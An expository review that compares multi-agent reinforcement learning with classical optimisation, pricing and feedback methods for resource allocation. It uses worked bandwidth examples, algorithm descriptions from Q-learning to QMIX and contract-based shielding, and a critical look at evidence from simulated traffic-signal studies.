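# Multi-agent reinforcement learning for resource allocation: what it offers over classical methods and where its evidence is thin

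## Allocation problems, classical methods and learning agents

Resource allocation means dividing a limited resource among competing tasks or users to meet an objective under constraints. The resource may be green time at a road junction, transmission power in a mobile network, processor time in a data centre or machine hours in a factory. Mathematicians have published methods for such problems since the early 1950s. Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), a newer approach, gives each part of the system its own decision-maker, called an agent, and the agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Its advocates say it works better than the older methods in systems that are large, change quickly or have no central controller.

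### The allocation problem

In its basic form the problem has n users and one resource, of which N units are available. Hady, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Resources Allocation Optimization*, a survey of the field, write it as the choice of amounts x₁, …, xₙ that

maximise f(x₁, …, xₙ)
subject to x₁ + … + xₙ ≤ N, and lᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ uᵢ for every user i.

The function f is the objective, a score for each possible division. The first constraint is the total capacity. The numbers lᵢ and uᵢ are the lower and upper limits for user i, such as a guaranteed minimum bandwidth or the most that one machine can absorb. Often f is separable, meaning it is a sum f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ) with one term per user. A planner who cares most about the worst-off user would maximise the smallest of these terms instead.

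Suppose a central optimiser divides 10 units of bandwidth among three users to maximise their total utility. User i gets utility wᵢ ln(xᵢ) from xᵢ units, where the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are 1, 2 and 2. The logarithm makes each further unit worth less. The marginal utility of user i, which is the gain per unit from a very small increase, is wᵢ/xᵢ. At the best division all three marginal utilities are equal, since otherwise the optimiser could raise total utility by moving a little bandwidth from a user with a low marginal utility to one with a high one. If λ is their common value, then xᵢ = wᵢ/λ and the three amounts add up to 5/λ. They must use up all 10 units, so λ is 0.5. An optimiser that knows the weights therefore gives the users 2, 4 and 4 units, for a total utility of about 6.24, against 6.02 for an equal split.

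Limits on individual users add little computation. Suppose that user 2 can take at most 3 units. The unrestricted answer was 4, so the optimiser fixes that amount at 3 and divides the other 7 units between users 1 and 3 in the ratio of their weights, which gives them 7/3 and 14/3. One family of exact algorithms works by repeating this step. Patriksson and Strömberg (2015), in *Algorithms for the continuous nonlinear resource allocation problem*, timed several such algorithms on problems with a single resource constraint and convex costs. Minimising a convex cost is equivalent to maximising a benefit with diminishing returns. They tested only instances in which λ has a closed formula, as it does above, and found that running time grew in proportion to the number of variables, up to 30 million.

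Machines, staff and trains, unlike bandwidth, come in whole units. A greedy algorithm still finds the best division if f is separable with diminishing returns and the total is the only shared constraint. It hands out one unit at a time to whichever user gains most from it, and in the three-user case it also arrives at 2, 4 and 4. The algorithm can fail when returns do not diminish. For example, a computing job that needs six processors gains nothing from the first five, so the algorithm never gives it any, however valuable the finished job would be. *Discrete Effort Distribution via Regret-enabled Greedy Algorithm* (2025) drops the assumption of diminishing returns, and the resulting problem includes as a special case the knapsack problem, the task of filling a bag of limited capacity with the most valuable set of items. No known algorithm solves every instance of the knapsack problem quickly.

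All of this concerns a single decision, but most systems for which engineers consider learning methods allocate repeatedly, and each decision affects the next. Hady and colleagues distinguish renewable resources such as processor time, whose limit resets every period, from non-renewable ones such as a budget, where one limit covers total use across all periods. Queues also link periods, since a car that gets no green light now is still waiting a minute later. The best allocation now therefore depends on what arrives later, which nobody knows for certain.

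### Classical methods

Classical methods are those that do not learn a policy by trial and error. A policy is a rule for choosing an action based on what the decision-maker observes.

Mathematical programming expresses the objective and constraints as formulas, and a solver searches for the best allocation. In linear programming, all the formulas are linear and amounts can be fractional. Integer programming requires whole numbers, which can make large problems much harder to solve. A solver that runs to completion returns a provably optimal answer, but it needs all the data in one place before it starts.

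Search heuristics give up that guarantee for speed. Simulated annealing makes random changes to a candidate allocation. To avoid getting stuck early, it sometimes accepts a worse allocation, but does so less often as the search goes on. Genetic algorithms keep a population of candidate allocations and recombine the better ones.

With pricing, users decide how much to buy. If the operator in the three-user case charges 0.5 per unit, each user maximises wᵢ ln(xᵢ) − 0.5xᵢ and buys 2wᵢ units. The users therefore buy 2, 4 and 4 units, without anyone telling the operator their weights. The right price is the λ of the central solution, and an operator can search for it by adjusting the price in response to demand. In an auction, users submit bids instead, and much of auction theory concerns rules that make honest bids the most profitable.

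Game theory studies what happens when users pursue their own ends. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no user can gain by changing only their own choice, and it can be much worse than the best division. Suppose each of the three users demands an amount, and all get nothing if the demands total more than 10. Demands of 8, 1 and 1 are then an equilibrium, because a user who asked for more would overload the link and one who asked for less would get less. Total utility is 2.08, compared with 6.24 under the best division. Cooperative game theory, a separate branch, studies coalitions and ways to share their gains.

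Two other families of methods suit repeated decisions. A feedback rule uses a fixed formula to compute each decision from the system's current state. For example, max-pressure control serves the traffic movements with the largest difference between upstream and downstream queues. Re-optimisation with forecasts, which control engineers call model predictive control, solves a problem covering the next minutes or hours, carries out only the first step, and solves again when new data arrive. According to *From Reinforcement Learning to Optimal Control* (2019), its most common version uses a deterministic model of the future, with one forecast and no uncertainty.

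How far learning methods differ from these is partly a matter of definition. *Stochastic Search for a Parametric Cost Function Approximation* (2022), a study of energy storage with rolling forecasts, sorts rules for repeated decisions into four classes:

- formulas that map states directly to actions
- optimisation problems with adjustable parameters
- rules that estimate the value of the state to which a decision leads
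- lookahead over a planning horizon

A formula of the first class can be a neural network as well as a simple linear function, so learning does not add a fifth class. Learning differs in how the rule is obtained. An engineer derives a classical rule from a model of the system, while a learning agent adjusts its rule based on the results. The distinction is not sharp, since engineers also tune the parameters of classical rules in simulation.

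### Reinforcement learning with one agent

In their 1996 survey *Reinforcement Learning*, Kaelbling, Littman and Moore described the field's problem as the one facing an agent that must learn to behave by trial and error in a changing environment. At each step the agent observes the environment's state and takes an action. The environment then returns a numerical reward and moves to a new state. For an operator who divides bandwidth every second, the state might be the data waiting in each user's queue, the action a division of the 10 units, and the reward minus the total amount left waiting. If the next state depends only on the current state, the action and chance, the model is a Markov decision process (MDP).

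The agent's aim, as Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines it, is a policy that makes the expected sum of rewards as large as possible. That expected sum, for a given policy and starting state, is the value of the state. If the process has no fixed end, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinks later rewards so that the sum stays finite. Values obey a recursion, the Bellman equation, which for the best policy reads

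V(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s, a) + γ · (expected V of the next state) ].

The equation splits a long problem into steps. For example, suppose an agent has 10 units of fuel for two days, and burning x units yields a reward of ln(x) on the first day and 4 ln(x) on the second, without discounting. Fuel left after the second day is worthless, so the value of starting that day with s units is 4 ln(s). On the first day the agent therefore maximises ln(x) + 4 ln(10 − x) by burning 2 units and keeping 8, whereas an agent that maximised only the first day's reward would burn all 10.

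Here the utility functions were known, and a classical optimiser would have found the same plan. A reinforcement learning agent doesn't need to know these functions or have any other model of what the users want. In the three-user case, it would try out divisions, receive the total utility of each as its reward, and shift towards those that scored well. But it needs many trials, and the early divisions are often poor.

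### Several agents

MARL places several learning agents in one environment. The standard model is the stochastic game, which has a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, probabilities of moving between states, and a reward function for each agent. The rewards and the next state depend on the joint action, meaning the actions all agents take in that step. A game is cooperative if all agents have the same reward, and purely competitive if there are two agents and their rewards always add up to zero. Many allocation problems lie in between. The three bandwidth users would be in a cooperative game if each received the total utility as its reward. If each received only its own wᵢ ln(xᵢ), they would compete for bandwidth but share an interest in not overloading the link.

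In a large network no user sees the whole state. The usual model of a team under this handicap is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, builds it from these parts:

- a set of agents, a set of states and a distribution over starting states
- a set of actions for each agent
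- transition probabilities, which depend on the state and the joint action
- a single reward function for the whole team
- a set of observations for each agent, and the probability of each combination of observations
- a horizon (the number of steps) or a discount factor

A solution is a joint policy, which consists of one local policy per agent. Each local policy maps the agent's own history of actions and observations to its next action. The history matters because one observation may leave the state unclear. For example, a short queue can mean that traffic is light or that an upstream junction is holding cars back. Amato notes that a policy based only on the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than one with memory, though it does well in simpler problems. Hady and colleagues define policies that take only the current observation as input.

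Memory and separate views make exact solutions very hard to compute. Suppose three agents each have two actions and two possible observations. Over three steps an agent can face seven different histories (one at the start, then two, then four), so it has 2⁷ = 128 deterministic policies, and the team has 128³, or about 2.1 million. With a fourth step the number of joint policies rises to about 35 trillion. An algorithm can solve a finite MDP in time polynomial in its size, but the finite-horizon Dec-POMDP is among the hardest problems in NEXP, a much larger class, and the known methods take doubly exponential time in the worst case. Amato adds that most real problems are too large for an exact solution under any of these models. Researchers who use MARL therefore look for good policies and rarely know how far those policies are from the best.

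Much of this difficulty would vanish if every agent saw the full state. A planner could then compute one central policy and give each agent a copy, and each would look up its own part of the joint action.

### Who trains and who acts

Amato sorts MARL methods into three categories by what information the agents have during training and during execution.

With centralised training and execution, one controller learns and then decides for all the agents. It can treat the team as a single agent whose action is the joint action, meaning the combination of every agent's action, so any ordinary reinforcement learning method works. Each decision can also use everything the agents have observed, which gives this approach the highest possible performance. But it requires fast and reliable communication at every step, and the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. If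 each user may request any whole number of units from 0 to 10, three users have 1,331 joint actions and ten users have about 26 billion.

With decentralised training and execution, each agent learns from its own observations. In the simplest version, independent learning, each agent treats the others as part of the environment. This approach makes the fewest assumptions and works for both competing and cooperating agents. It is also the only option when the agents have no simulator or other place to train together and must learn during operation.

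Centralised training with decentralised execution is the most common arrangement. During training, the agents may use any available information, including one another's policies and the hidden state of a simulator. Afterwards, each agent acts only on its local observations and doesn't need to communicate. In a road network, for example, the training algorithm could use data on every queue in a simulated city, while the trained controller at each junction would use data only on the queues at its own approaches.

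### The case for MARL

Hady and colleagues condense the argument for MARL over classical methods into a table of five aspects. In substance it runs as follows.

| Aspect | Weakness they see in classical methods | Strength they see in MARL |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptability | Assume a static or predictable system and do not react in real time | Agents keep learning and adjust to changing conditions |
| Scalability | Need heavy computation and do worse as the system grows | Training and decisions are spread over many agents |
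| Decentralisation | Often depend on a central controller with global knowledge | Agents decide for themselves and coordinate |
| Partial observability | Need a full or simplified view and cope badly with uncertainty | Dec-POMDP methods work from incomplete local observations |
| Heterogeneity | Fit uniform models and struggle with unlike agents or tasks | Each agent can learn a specialised policy |

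The rows are based mostly on arguments about computation and communication. A solver has to solve its equations again whenever demand shifts, and in a power grid or a vehicle network the answer may come too late. It also has to gather data from the whole system first, which uses bandwidth and creates a single point of failure. Agents with local policies avoid both steps. Heterogeneity matters, according to the survey, because bandwidth, energy and memory have different constraints and serve competing goals, which classical methods can handle only after considerable adjustment.

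This is only an argument, since the table contains no figures and cites no experiments. Many of the references in the surrounding text document the difficulty, such as sudden swings in demand for cloud computing, without comparing ways of dealing with it. The survey's long review of applications mainly records which algorithm researchers applied to which problem. Where it reports a result, the comparison is often among learning methods. For example, a study of task scheduling in fog computing (computing on devices near the users) compared three reinforcement learning algorithms and found that one performed best. Another table lists algorithms that researchers have run in four public simulators, and all of them are learning algorithms.

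The classical side of the comparison is also incomplete. Hady and colleagues review linear programming, search heuristics and game theory, but omit prices and auctions, and re-optimisation with forecasts. The closest they come to feedback control is rules based on fuzzy logic. Re-optimisation and feedback control are both designed for changing conditions.

The five strengths also do not clearly belong to any one form of MARL. For rapidly changing environments, the survey recommends full centralisation, arguing that a controller that sees everything can quickly recalculate the whole allocation, and it warns that decentralised agents may respond more slowly because they lack information. For large systems, it recommends decentralised training because a central controller cannot keep up, and says that decentralised agents respond faster there. It presents centralised training with decentralised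 execution as the compromise, again without figures for what is lost.

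## How a group of learners is trained to allocate resources

Most MARL algorithms extend a single-agent learning rule to a team. They differ mainly in what the agents share during training and in how each agent learns what it contributed to the team's result.

### Two rules for a single agent

Q-learning, which dates from around 1990, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the expected sum of rewards if the agent takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. After each step the algorithm compares this estimate with what happened and corrects a fraction α of the difference:

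Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · (max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)) − Q(s, a) ].

Suppose a traffic signal's reward is minus the number of queuing cars, and it estimates the value of switching phase at −40. It switches, 8 cars are left queuing, and its highest estimate for any action in the new state is −30. With a discount factor γ = 0.9, the target for the update is −8 + 0.9 × (−30) = −35, so with a learning rate α = 0.1 the estimate rises to −39.5. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate but sometimes picks one at random to learn about the alternatives. In large problems, a neural network replaces the table of estimates. If the agent observes only part of the state s, it uses its history h of actions and observations instead.

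Policy gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The policy π(a | h) assigns a probability to each action, and its parameters ψ are usually the weights of a neural network. In the actor-critic version, this policy is the actor, and a second network, the critic, estimates the value V(h) of each history. After each step the algorithm computes δ = r + γV(h′) − V(h), which is positive if the action turned out better than the critic's estimate, and updates

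ψ ← ψ + α δ ∇ log π(a | h).

The update makes the action more likely if δ is positive and less likely if it is negative. A large update can ruin a policy that was working, so Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used variant from 2017, removes the incentive for large changes. With a typical setting, raising the probability of a good action above 1.2 times its old value does not further improve the training objective.

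### Independent learners

In independent Q-learning, each agent i applies the first rule to its own history and actions:

Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) ← Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) + α [ r + γ · (max over aᵢ′ of Qᵢ(hᵢ′, aᵢ′)) − Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) ].

The other agents do not appear in the formula, but they are learning too, so the agent's environment keeps changing and the method may not converge.

Independent PPO (IPPO) gives each agent an actor and a critic that receive only local information. Amato points out that standard implementations nevertheless use parameter sharing, in which all agents train a single network on their combined data. Strictly speaking, this is centralised training. The agents can still behave differently, because their histories differ and the network can take an agent label as an extra input, but a shared policy works best for agents with similar roles.

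### Critics with more information

The critic does not help choose actions after training, so, as Murphy notes, it can use information that the agents will not have in operation.

Multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient (MADDPG), from 2017, suits continuous amounts such as transmission power. Each agent has an actor μᵢ, which turns its observation oᵢ into an amount aᵢ, and a critic Qᵢ, which takes the observations and actions of all n agents as input. Training moves the actor's parameters θᵢ in the direction of the average of

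∇μᵢ(oᵢ) · ∂Qᵢ(o₁, …, oₙ, a₁, …, aₙ)/∂aᵢ.

The first factor gives the change in parameters that makes the actor take more. The second measures how the critic's estimate changes if agent i takes slightly more while the others keep their amounts. Because each agent has its own critic, the agents can have different rewards.

Multi-agent PPO (MAPPO) uses the same update as IPPO but adds global information to the critic's input. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) compared the two on four sets of cooperative games, none of which is an allocation problem. In battles from the video game StarCraft, their win rates were very similar. In five-player Hanabi, a card game with a maximum score of 25, MAPPO averaged 23.0 points and IPPO 20.8. Amato reports that centralised and local critics are equivalent in theory under mild assumptions.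 In experiments they often perform about equally well, and a centralised critic sometimes does worse because it has too much information to process.

### Value decomposition

Value decomposition extends Q-learning to a team with one reward. Value decomposition networks (VDN), from 2017, approximate the team's Q-value by a sum with one term per agent:

Q(h, a) ≈ Q₁(h₁, a₁) + … + Qₙ(hₙ, aₙ).

For each recorded step, training reduces the squared difference between the sum of the agents' Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) and the target r + γ · (sum over i of max over aᵢ′ of Qᵢ(hᵢ′, aᵢ′)). All n networks learn from this one error. After training, each agent keeps its own network and takes the action with the highest Qᵢ. Each term in the sum contains only one agent's action, so maximising the terms separately also maximises the sum. For three bandwidth users who can each request 0 to 10 units, the algorithm compares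 33 values instead of 1,331, one for each combination of requests.

QMIX, from 2018, replaces the sum with a mixing network whose output never falls when one of the Qᵢ rises. Its weights are kept non-negative to guarantee this, and another network computes them from the global state. The best joint action still consists of each agent's own best action, but some agents can now count more than others, and how much they count can vary. In a road network, for example, the queue at one junction could count for more when the road behind it is nearly full. Amato notes that the approximation should fail when an agent's best action depends on what others do in the same step. This happens when several users share a link that they must not overload.

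### Mean-field methods

A critic that takes every agent's action as input becomes impractical with hundreds of agents. Mean-field methods replace the individual actions with a summary. Bhustali, Morato and colleagues (2026), in *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe them as modelling how each agent interacts with statistics of the whole population. In mean-field Q-learning, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2018, each agent learns a value Qᵢ(s, aᵢ, mᵢ), where mᵢ is the average action of its neighbours. With discrete actions, mᵢ is the share of neighbours who chose each one. The update is

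Qᵢ(s, aᵢ, mᵢ) ← Qᵢ(s, aᵢ, mᵢ) + α [ rᵢ + γ · vᵢ(s′) − Qᵢ(s, aᵢ, mᵢ) ],

where vᵢ(s′) is the agent's expected Q-value in the next state under its current policy and its neighbours' average action there.

Suppose 100 drivers each choose between two roads. There are 2¹⁰⁰ joint actions in each state, but a driver who counts only how many of the other 99 took the first road has 200 cases to learn, since there are 100 possible counts for each of the driver's two choices. Counting this way assumes that it doesn't matter which drivers made which choice. That is reasonable if the vehicles are similar, but less so if one is a lorry that blocks the road.

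The methods need the following information:

| Method | In training | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Independent Q-learning, IPPO | Own observations, actions and reward | Own observations |
| MADDPG | Observations and actions of all agents | Own observations |
| MAPPO | Own observations, plus global information for the critic | Own observations |
| VDN | Observations and actions of all agents, team reward | Own observations |
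| QMIX | As for VDN, usually with the global state | Own observations |
| Mean-field Q-learning | State, own reward, neighbours' average action | State, neighbours' average action |

### Dividing the credit

When a team receives one reward, each agent has to find out how much its own action contributed, which is called the credit assignment problem. Suppose 25 traffic signals share a reward equal to minus the total number of queuing cars, and each junction's queue varies independently with a standard deviation of 3 cars. The total then has a standard deviation of 15 cars. To estimate the average result of an action to within a standard error of one car, a signal needs 225 trials using the total, but only 9 using its own queue. A signal with a bad policy may also receive a high reward because the other 24 did well, and the update then reinforces its mistakes.

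The simplest remedy is a local reward. In *Systematic Analyses of Reinforcement Learning Controllers in Signalized Urban Corridors*, Song, Eder and colleagues (2026) set each decentralised controller's reward to the negative of the queue lengths at its own junction, and used the network total only for a central controller. But with a local reward, a signal can shorten its own queue by sending cars into a neighbour's. *Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intelligent Traffic Control* (2025) instead uses the sum of the local rewards to train a single policy for nine junctions. This removes the incentive to shift queues but makes each junction's contribution harder to detect.

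VDN and QMIX learn the division from data. The term Qᵢ depends only on agent i's history and action, so over many episodes it comes to reflect the part of the reward that varies with them, much as a regression separates the effects of several variables. Counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients (COMA), from 2018, uses a centralised critic to calculate each agent's credit. It takes the critic's estimate for the actual joint action and subtracts the average estimate over agent i's possible actions, weighted by their probabilities, with the other agents' actions unchanged. If a traffic signal chooses between two phases with equal probability, and the critic's estimates are −50 for the chosen phase and −60 for the alternative, the average is −55 and the signal's credit is +5. The credit depends on the accuracy of the critic, which must estimate the outcomes of actions the agent did not take.

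### From simulator to signal controller

In traffic signal control, for example, the resource is green time and each junction is an agent. In *A Distributionally Robust Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Intelligent Intersection Control*, Pei, Borger and colleagues (2026) trained controllers for a grid of 25 identical junctions and for 30 differently shaped junctions in a model of central Monaco. Both networks ran in SUMO, a simulator that models every vehicle. Software such as SUMO-RL connects SUMO to standard learning libraries. According to *VissimRL* (2026), SUMO-RL treats each junction as a separate module and lets researchers define their own observations and rewards.

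In the grid, each signal observes the number of vehicles approaching in each lane and how long the first one has waited. It also receives the vehicle counts of its immediate neighbours. Every 5 seconds it chooses one of five phases, each of which gives green to a set of movements that do not conflict. A change of phase includes 2 seconds of yellow and all-red. The reward is

rᵢ = −(sum over incoming lanes of [queue + 0.2 × waiting time in seconds]).

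With queues of 6, 3, 1 and 0 cars and waiting times of 20, 10, 5 and 0 seconds, the reward is −(10 + 0.2 × 35) = −17. The queue term discourages congestion that spreads to other junctions, and the waiting term stops the controller from leaving a few cars at a red light indefinitely. Pei and colleagues dropped waiting times from the reward for Monaco because the uneven road lengths there made the reward too variable for stable learning.

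*Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) describes the training loop for a PPO controller. The agent reads the traffic state from the SUMO simulator, works out which actions the signal rules allow, and picks one. The simulator then runs until the next decision. The program stores the observations, actions and rewards, and updates the actor and critic at the end of each episode.

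In the study by Pei and colleagues, each training episode lasts 6,600 simulated seconds, during which each signal makes 1,320 decisions. The episode runs through 11 traffic patterns, such as heavy north–south traffic or traffic towards the centre, for ten minutes each. After a million training steps, a second learning algorithm chooses the traffic instead. Every ten minutes it mixes the 11 patterns to maximise total waiting time, while the signals keep learning for another 1,000 episodes. On the grid, the average queue fell from 94.5 to 16.7 cars under PPO, but only from 115.0 to 109.0 under independent advantage actor-critic, an older method. Some of the improvement may come from longer training, because the extra episodes add 1.32 million decisions per signal and the study compares the resulting controllers with the original ones, not with ones trained equally long on the fixed schedule.

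After training, the learners stop updating their policies. Pei and colleagues tested each fixed policy on ten simulated hours of each traffic pattern, including one that had not occurred in training.

Song and colleagues used a simpler design, in which signals control three junctions along a main road. Every 17 seconds, each signal observes the traffic density on its incoming lanes and either keeps the current phase or switches. They trained the signals in 500 simulations of 10,000 seconds each, with 700 vehicles per hour on each approach, and kept the policy with the highest reward. An operator would install this policy as a fixed function that takes a few densities as input and returns "keep" or "switch".

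With parameter sharing, the same function can run at any junction of this type. Song and colleagues copied it without retraining to 13 junctions along a longer main road with traffic in one direction. With the junctions 700 metres apart, about 57% of the vehicles on the main road passed all 13 signals without stopping. The figure for a single junction was 93%, so if the 13 junctions operated independently at that rate, about 39% would pass them all without stopping. The difference suggests that the signals are coordinated through the groups of cars travelling from one junction to the next, even though no messages pass between them. All the junctions in both studies were simulated.

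PPO is the usual choice in recent work on traffic signals. Song and colleagues used no other learning algorithm, and *A Hierarchical Signal Coordination and Control System* (2025) uses it both for individual signals and for a coordinator above them. Pei and colleagues tested PPO alongside two older actor-critic methods and a form of independent Q-learning with linear regression. In maintenance planning, which allocates inspections and repairs, Bhustali and colleagues compared a broader set, including both value decomposition and actor-critic methods. By contrast, Hady and colleagues reviewed work mostly from 2020 to 2024, and their table of applications lists MADDPG in telecommunications, energy and transport, but not the value decomposition methods VDN and QMIX.

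### Capacity and safety limits

An allocation also has to respect limits. Conflicting traffic movements must never get a green light at the same time, and the combined use of a link can't exceed its capacity. The learning rules above don't include such constraints, so designers add them in one of five ways.

**Penalties.** The designer subtracts a penalty from the reward for each violation. In the earlier bandwidth example, one more unit is worth 0.5 at the best division under the 10-unit limit. If the penalty were 0.4 per excess unit, the best policy would have the three users take 12.5 units in total, because extra bandwidth is worth more than the penalty up to that point. A penalty of at least 0.5 would keep the total at 10, but the designer rarely knows this threshold in advance. A very large penalty can lead agents to leave capacity unused to avoid violations.

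**Lagrange multipliers.** Here the algorithm adjusts the penalty itself. If C is the average use of the resource and d the limit, the agents maximise reward − λ(C − d), and after each round the algorithm updates

λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − d)),

where η is a step size. If λ starts at 0.4 and η is 0.01, the users take 12.5 units and λ rises to 0.425. They then take about 11.8 units, and the process continues until λ reaches 0.5 and the total is 10. This is the same search for a price that an operator can carry out without learning agents. The method controls average use, so single steps can still exceed the limit, and violations are common early in training.

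**Action masking** sets the probability of every forbidden action to zero before the agent chooses. It works well for rules that concern one agent. For example, the PPO controller in *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* chooses only among actions that satisfy the ring–barrier rules, which define which movements may run together and in what order. Shared limits are harder to enforce this way. If each bandwidth user's mask must be safe whatever the others do, the largest permitted requests can add up to at most 10. This amounts to a fixed division, so no user can borrow capacity that another leaves idle.

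**Projection** replaces the agents' proposed allocation with the nearest one that satisfies the constraints. If three users request 2, 6 and 6 units from a supply of 10, the nearest feasible division takes 4/3 from each, which leaves them about 0.67, 4.67 and 4.67. This step requires collecting all the requests, so execution is no longer fully decentralised. Finding the nearest division is also a classical allocation problem, with a convex cost and a single resource constraint.

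**Shielding.** A shield blocks or replaces actions that could lead to a violation, immediately or later. Designers derive it from a formal safety rule and a model of the environment. In *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026) argue that penalties are not enough to verify that a policy will be safe in use, and address limits that agents share. In their basic example, two agents each choose 0 or 1, and only the joint choice (1, 1) is unsafe. The agents could be two machines on a circuit that can power only one of them. The best joint action is (1, 0), but independent masks must forbid 1 to both agents because each might choose it at the same time as the other. If agent 2 promises always to choose 0, agent 1 can safely choose 1.

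Adalat and colleagues call a set of such promises, one per agent, a contract. Before training, a program lists candidate contracts and keeps those that pass two checks. First, the promises together must imply the safety rule for the whole team. Second, from the starting state onwards, each agent must always have at least one permitted action, and no combination of permitted actions may break a promise. Each contract that passes gives every agent a mask, so the agents need no central controller in operation. During training, a selection algorithm tries contracts for blocks of episodes and increasingly favours those with a high team reward. It switches contracts only between episodes, so every episode is safe from start to finish.

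The six test environments include a warehouse in which two robots compete for floor space. A robot without a load must not stay in the way of one that carries a requested shelf. Contracts can enforce this rule, but independent masks cannot, because in some positions the blocking robot has no action that is safe against every possible move of the other. In the environments where independent masks were possible, teams using contracts earned higher rewards and came close to a shielded central controller. But the teams were small, and the search took a lot of computation. In the largest cases, the program examined up to 12,001 contracts, of which at most 390 passed. The selection algorithm is also not guaranteed to find the best contract.

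In a mathematical program, by contrast, the limit x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≤ 10 is part of the problem. Every solution the solver reports as feasible satisfies it, apart from rounding errors, even if the solver stops before finding the best one. If no allocation satisfies all the constraints, a solver that runs to completion reports that. When capacity drops from 10 units to 8, the operator changes one number, whereas agents that learned the old limit through penalties need more training. The solver enforces only the constraints in the model, so a wrong capacity figure can produce an allocation that fails in practice.

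A certified shield gives a similar guarantee under similar conditions. Adalat and colleagues prove safety for a finite model that contains every transition relevant to the safety rule. Proving that a policy is safe therefore requires a model of the environment, even though reinforcement learning can find the policy without one.

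## Adaptivity: reacting, generalising and learning on the job

Hady and colleagues put adaptability first among the advantages they claim for MARL. The word can mean that a controller reacts to the current state, that it still works in conditions missing from its training, or that it keeps learning after installation. Classical controllers have reacted to the current state for decades. The tests of generalisation and continued learning covered here, all on simulated traffic signals, have given mixed results.

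### Three meanings of "adaptive"

Suppose user 1 in the bandwidth example suddenly needs more capacity, so its weight rises from 1 to 4 while the other two stay at 2. The best division of the 10 units changes from 2, 4 and 4 to 5, 2.5 and 2.5.

A policy can react to this change if its input includes the weights. The policy is a fixed function, but a new input produces a new division. The quality of that division depends on how well the policy generalises. If the weights in training never exceeded 2, a neural network may handle a weight of 4 poorly, because it lies outside the range of the training data. This difference between the conditions of training and use is called distribution shift.

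A policy that does not observe the weights cannot react to them. It keeps giving the users 2, 4 and 4 units, for a total utility of 8.32, when 10.10 is now possible. To find the better division, the agent has to learn on the job, by trying alternatives and updating its parameters while the system is running.

Classical methods can also follow the change. A central optimiser can solve the problem again with the new weight. An operator who sets a price can raise it instead. At the old price of 0.5 per unit, the users now ask for 8, 4 and 4 units, or 16 in total. Raising the price to 0.8 reduces total demand to 10. The policies stay the same, and no training is needed.

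Feedback rules for traffic signals, such as max-pressure control or a greedy rule that gives green to the phase with the most approaching vehicles, react in the same sense. If a football match ends and one approach fills with traffic, both rules respond at their next decision, and re-optimisation with forecasts responds at its next calculation.

### The argument from changing conditions

The argument for MARL has three premises and a conclusion:

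1. Conditions in real systems change.
2. Classical methods assume that conditions do not change.
3. Learning agents keep adjusting to what happens.
4. MARL therefore suits changing systems better than classical methods do.

Conditions change at very different speeds. Queues grow and shrink within seconds, a crash may block a lane for half an hour, and demand drifts over months and years. Equipment also fails. Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sim2Signal*, cite a seven-month study of 2,263 freeway detectors in which a quarter reported no data and the rest missed 29% of their measurements on average.

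The second premise is true of fixed-time signals, which repeat a timetable that engineers base on past traffic counts. Cabrejas-Egea, Zhang and Walton (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, note that these timetables need costly local knowledge and get worse as demand changes. But many other signals respond to current traffic. Actuated control, which *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* treats as current practice, extends or ends a green phase based on detector readings. SCATS and SCOOT, two widely used systems from around 1980, also adjust the length of the signal cycle, the share of green for each approach and the timing between neighbouring junctions.

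A weaker version of the premise is easier to defend. In *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents*, Nguyen, Azevedo and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that these systems respond in real time, but say the systems often struggle with large disruptions. A hand-written rule reacts only in the ways its designer chose, and a forecast can be wrong.

The third premise confuses two meanings of "adjust". Agents adjust their parameters during training, but in most experiments, including those of Pei and colleagues and of Song and colleagues, this stops before the test. The learned policy then reacts to traffic by a fixed feedback rule, as max-pressure does. Its rule may be better than max-pressure, since training can fit its response to the local roads in more detail than an engineer would by hand. If so, its advantage comes from fitting the training conditions,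 and distribution shift can remove it.

Few learned policies are installed on real streets, so we can infer little from the share that are frozen. Nguyen and colleagues describe learned signal control as largely undeployed. They list three ways to introduce it: training entirely in a simulator, learning only on the real road, and training in a simulator before learning further on the road. With the first, the policy is frozen from installation. With the other two, the third premise still holds, but drivers must put up with the agent's exploratory actions.

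### New demand patterns

Early evidence that a frozen policy can cope with changing demand came from a comparison with commercial signal controllers. Cabrejas-Egea and colleagues trained agents for single junctions in the simulator Vissim, with a constant 400 vehicles per hour in each lane, then tested the best agents for an hour in which demand rose and fell as on a typical day. The commercial controllers included MOVA, which extends a green phase as long as its estimate of delay justifies it, and Surtrac, which schedules groups of approaching vehicles and sends its plans to neighbouring junctions.

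At a simple crossing with two phases, the total delay over all vehicles was 21,287 seconds with the best of three learning agents, 27,188 with MOVA, 29,008 with Surtrac and 143,661 with a signal that simply cycled through its phases. The best learner beat MOVA by only a few seconds per vehicle, and another learner did worse than MOVA. At a busier junction with three lanes on each approach, the total delay was 260,258 seconds with MOVA, and 135,221 and 155,563 with the two learners.

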